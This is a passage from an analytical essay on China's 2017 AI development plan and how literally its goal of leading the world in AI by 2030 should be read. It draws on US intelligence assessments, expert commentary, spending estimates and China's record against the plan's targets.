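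The agencies said less about Chinese coordination in 2026 than in 2025. They dropped the "national-level strategy" from the key sentence, although they still listed government funding among the drivers of AI adoption in China, along with talent, data and foreign partnerships. The 2026 assessment also offers a motive that has little to do with a Chinese master plan, saying that the American lead in AI is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". The agencies wrote that leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", the same phrase the State Council's translators used for what China hoped to gain.

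Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 assessment to Congress as Director of National Intelligence. In her prepared remarks for the Senate on 18 March, she repeated the claim about displacing the United States almost word for word (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The next day, she told the House that "the IC assesses" this to be China's aim (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). That wording presents the claim as the intelligence community's (IC's) judgement, not as a quotation of Chinese policy. She gave neither committee a source or a level of confidence for it.

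China rejects the agencies' general picture. Responding to the 2025 assessment, Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. His quoted response criticizes American motives but doesn't address the specific claim about 2030.

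The agencies may well have evidence they cannot publish. The foreword to the 2026 assessment offers policymakers "additional information in a classified setting", and intercepted conversations or internal party documents could show that Chinese leaders privately define success as displacing the United States. That would settle the question of purpose, which the plan leaves open. But the assessments give the same date as the plan, so the plan is very probably one of the agencies' sources. Without knowing what else the agencies have, readers should give their judgement some weight but not treat the plan and the assessments as independent evidence.

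## The objection that the goal is read too literally

The plan's four English translators were among the first to disagree about how literally to take it. On 1 August 2017, twelve days after the State Council released the plan, Creemers and colleagues published three short analyses, each with a different view.

Rogier Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre, wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". Sending someone to the Moon and back is a single, clear objective, and everyone can tell whether it has succeeded. He compared the plan to "a Santa's list", with little insight into how to get the items except by spending money. He added that the drafters had included some passages only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose agreement they needed. If so, a striking phrase in the plan may be the result of a bargain and poor evidence of what the leadership intends. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI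 gave Congress the opposite view in 2023, telling a House Armed Services subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo project", according to Time.

Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan. He wrote that officials spend "real political capital" on drafting such a document, and he expected considerable resources to follow. But he thought it would be equally wrong to see the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination", because Chinese leaders were mainly thinking about domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

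Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan to stay relevant. They doubted its officials would lead much, since private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but thought the private sector's existing momentum might matter more than any government plan.

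They also questioned what leading in AI could mean. A company with the best language software for Chinese users, for instance, might not be able to sell it in other languages. That example is weaker now, because large language models work in many languages and American companies build products on Chinese models. The wider point still holds, because a country can lead in one part of AI and be well behind in another.

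Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously. She thought the plan went beyond rhetoric because it had a detailed research agenda with "sustained focus and significant funding". Her claim about funding was partly a forecast, since the plan has no overall budget.

### How a goal becomes a project

Matt Sheehan, who wrote MacroPolo's 2018 account of the plan, agreed with Creemers that it was a wish list but thought Creemers had underestimated its potential effect. He contrasted AI with China's high-speed rail network, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built over a decade for around $360 billion. Sheehan argued that AI had too many uses for this kind of planning, and that most of the initiative would come from private companies.

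In his account, the State Council first announces a headline goal and lists hundreds of technologies it would like to see. Local officials then read the list with their careers in mind. The Communist Party does not publish its detailed criteria for evaluating them, but the State Council's endorsement suggests that AI projects will help them stand out. MacroPolo's map of local AI projects describes the goal as "a high-profile signal to local government officials" that promoting AI would bring rewards.

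An ambitious official picks items that suit the area and supports them with subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects. Sheehan's examples include the police in Changping, a district of Beijing, who spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that set up there. Such projects give companies customers and data, and attract new start-ups and more money for research.

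Sheehan expected plenty of waste and corruption, "likely tens of billions of dollars worth of it". He thought officials in Beijing and the provinces understood this and were betting that the economic gains would be larger.

On this account, Beijing has much less control than the blueprint reading assumes, because local officials decide what to build. Sheehan made exceptions for AI chips and various military projects, which he thought the government was running from the top. He also thought the wish list would work better for spreading proven technology than for producing fundamental breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. That was a good forecast, because the most important Chinese advance since then, DeepSeek's R1, came from a private company, not from a local government project.

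### Local plans before the national one

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng thinks that much of the influence ran from the provinces to Beijing. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) cites a count of 20 AI plans that 14 provinces issued in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council's plan. Zeng argues that the State Council turned existing local initiatives into a national plan, and that some provinces then relabelled their old plans to benefit from central support.

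Zeng's best evidence against close coordination is the provinces' targets. Eleven provinces published 2020 targets for the size of their core AI industries. These targets total 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion, and Shanghai's and Sichuan's together would have been enough to meet it. A government running a single programme would presumably have divided the national target among the provinces, but these provinces were competing for the same companies, investors and engineers. In Beijing, four central agencies were also competing for control of AI policy.

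His evidence about timing is less convincing. His example of an early local plan, which Guangdong issued in February 2016, concerns "intelligent manufacturing", and Beijing had launched "Made in China 2025" the year before. Some of the plans he treats as local initiatives may therefore have been responses to earlier central policy. Provinces also responded quickly to the 2017 plan, which spurred more than 20 of them to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

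Zeng goes too far in calling geopolitical factors "largely irrelevant". He himself quotes Xi Jinping describing AI as a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". But he makes a good case that most of the people carrying out the plan had other motives. A mayor could promote AI to attract investment, or an entrepreneur to make money, without caring whether China passed the United States.

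### The $150 billion error

The most concrete misreading is to treat the plan's 2030 target for the size of China's AI industry, 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion), as money that China would invest. In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), Darrell West and John Allen first wrote that China had "set a national goal of investing $150 billion in AI", but later correctly described a plan to "build a domestic industry worth almost $150 billion". Brookings' *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence* makes the same error in stronger terms, stating that China had "committed to investing $150 billion".

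Another figure spread in a similar way. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned AI research budget of about $4 billion. But Acharya and Arnold, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that she did not say the figure referred to public spending or to research, and that her method is not public. MIT Technology Review called the figure's origin "something of a mystery".

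Acharya and Arnold estimated that China spent $2 billion to $8.4 billion on public AI research in 2018, and concluded that it was probably not dramatically outspending the US government. Their estimate covers a single year, so it is not directly comparable with a $150 billion investment spread over more than a decade. Spending at that rate every year from 2018 to 2030 would total between $26 billion and about $109 billion. Total public spending could therefore end up close to $150 billion by coincidence, particularly if it has grown since 2018, but it is still an error to treat the $150 billion figure as a promise.

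Even the CSET range may be too precise. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, found only about $138 million of AI spending in the three Chinese civilian research programmes it examined. It concluded that nobody could use such data to credibly estimate the government's wider civilian spending on AI research.

The Chinese state also pays for more than research. Sheehan wrote in 2018 that local governments were putting tens of billions of dollars into all kinds of AI activities. Some of the money goes through "guidance funds", which are state-backed venture funds that also raise private capital. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds with a plausible interest in AI and a combined target of $628 billion, but guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced. On generous assumptions, the 48 funds invested between $2 billion and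 $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018.

The state has since put much more money into chips. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes three rounds of the national semiconductor fund, the last worth 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. McKay's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* describes a separate state fund of 60 billion yuan for early-stage AI projects. These sums are better evidence than the 2017 plan for the blueprint reading's claim about funding, although chips have many uses besides AI.

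### China's record against the targets

The first industry target, 150 billion yuan for 2020, looked unrealistic shortly before it fell due. Zeng cites a widely used estimate of only 57 billion yuan for the core industry in 2019. Forecasts for 2020 ranged from 40 to 160 billion, and most were far below the target. Total financing for Chinese AI companies also fell by about 35% in 2019.

The official count for 2025, more than 1.2 trillion yuan, is about 21 times the 2019 estimate. The industry grew fast, but much of that increase probably comes from different ways of counting, since officials and companies both had reasons to apply the AI label broadly.

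The technological targets are easier to check against outside evidence. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, assessed China's AI capability in 2019 testimony to the USCC, which CSET published as *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*. He divided national AI capability into measurable parts and compared China with the United States on each. These included scientific inputs and outputs, such as talent and research, layers of the industry from chips and basic software to finished applications, and separate fields such as computer vision and language processing. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology.

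Events over the next few years supported his view. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that many in the Communist Party believed around 2021 that China had largely caught up. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in what became the most important part of the field. So in some areas China met its 2020 target of keeping "in step" with the most advanced countries, but not in the one that mattered most two years later.

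China has a better claim to have met the 2025 target, which required only that some technologies and applications lead the world. It was already ahead in facial recognition, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

The 2030 goal is more ambitious, and the best American models are still ahead. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more", and the leading Chinese models were still some months behind in December. Chan attributed much of China's difficulty to limited computing power. American export controls and a shortage of capital both restrict China's access to it. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But a lag of several months could disappear before 2030, so China's record does not show that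 the goal is out of reach.

### Changes of course since 2017

Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as much less steady than a fixed blueprint should have produced. In their account, the government loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. Light regulation and heavy investment lasted until early 2020. The government then cracked down on technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigating the ride-hailing company Didi. After ChatGPT appeared, and with the economy in trouble, regulators softened their draft rules for generative AI. DeepSeek's success in 2025 restored the leadership's confidence while the economy remained weak, which made the government's next move harder to predict.

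If the Chinese government had only wanted to overtake the United States, it would have had little reason to weaken its best companies in 2020. Its leaders evidently also wanted political control, and for two years they put it ahead of growth. But they may have thought this was safe because they believed they were already winning.

AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy, began as another loose goal. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it "more like a policy meme" than a specific policy, because it did not divide responsibilities among ministries. Provinces responded much as they had after 2017. Liaoning, for example, set a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

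The State Council's August 2025 document made AI Plus more specific by setting adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear how adoption would be measured, or whether the percentages refer to people, companies or something else. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan presented both a pessimistic and an optimistic case for the programme.

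Ding has also found China weakest in adoption. In 2023, Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that China's adoption of cloud computing and industrial software lagged "far behind the US", according to Delaney's report in the South China Morning Post. The gap in cloud computing was still large in 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert views on China's new five-year plan, the consultant Kendra Schaefer puts cloud utilisation at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

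The five-year plan that runs to 2030 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. But Ben Murphy, a translator at CSET, found the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". He also noted that it gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical approaches in state-funded projects.

Triolo, who had doubted in 2017 that a government plan would be decisive, was more impressed this time. He thought Beijing was now building "the financial plumbing" for AI, chips and robotics through bank lending, government purchases of computing services and industrial pilot projects. But he still described five-year plans as "high-level guidance" that leaves Beijing flexibility in how it achieves its priorities.

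Schaefer described an attempt to correct the waste Sheehan had predicted. Local governments had raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without enough demand or electricity. The plan gives Beijing more say over where new ones are built. On data centres, at least, Chinese policy has moved closer to a blueprint since 2017.

### The case for taking a loose goal seriously

Supporters of the blueprint reading can accept that the plan was vague, that provinces competed and that officials wasted money, and still expect China to succeed. Solar power is a good precedent. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, notes in the DigiChina collection that China installed 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025. He calls the green technology revolution "a huge mess", yet Chinese manufacturers can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. He adds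 that Chinese planners have tended to promise too little on clean energy, so reading a plan literally can lead foreigners to underestimate China as well as overestimate it.

The comparison with solar fits the effort to spread cheap open models and robots better than the effort to build the most advanced models. Solar manufacturers succeed by making a known product more cheaply and in larger quantities. The most advanced models depend more on research and on chips that the United States tries to keep from China, and local subsidies cannot easily replace either.

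The 2017 plan also led to further policies, which is hard to explain if it was only a slogan. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, the main central agencies issued documents and created new supervisory bodies within months. In December 2017 the industry ministry published its three-year action plan, which, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), singled out intelligent sensors and neural-network chips. Singer and Sheehan call the 2017 plan a "catalyzing force" and explain that it redirected existing government venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions that private investors avoided. Some of this investment would have happened anyway, but probably not so quickly or in so many places. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* credits Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with "remarkable efforts" since 2017, but suggests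 that the plan's targets were "educated guesses".

Military uses of AI give Washington a further reason for concern, whether or not China meets any deadline. In his 2019 study for CNAS, Gregory Allen found that most of China's leadership considered greater military use of AI inevitable and was "aggressively pursuing it". China was already exporting armed autonomous systems. CSET researchers later examined more than 18,300 contracts awarded by the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies and, according to the South China Morning Post, estimated that military spending on AI was between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year. Anyone whose main worry is military AI has little need to cite the 2030 goal, because procurement contracts are much better evidence of what the Chinese military is buying.
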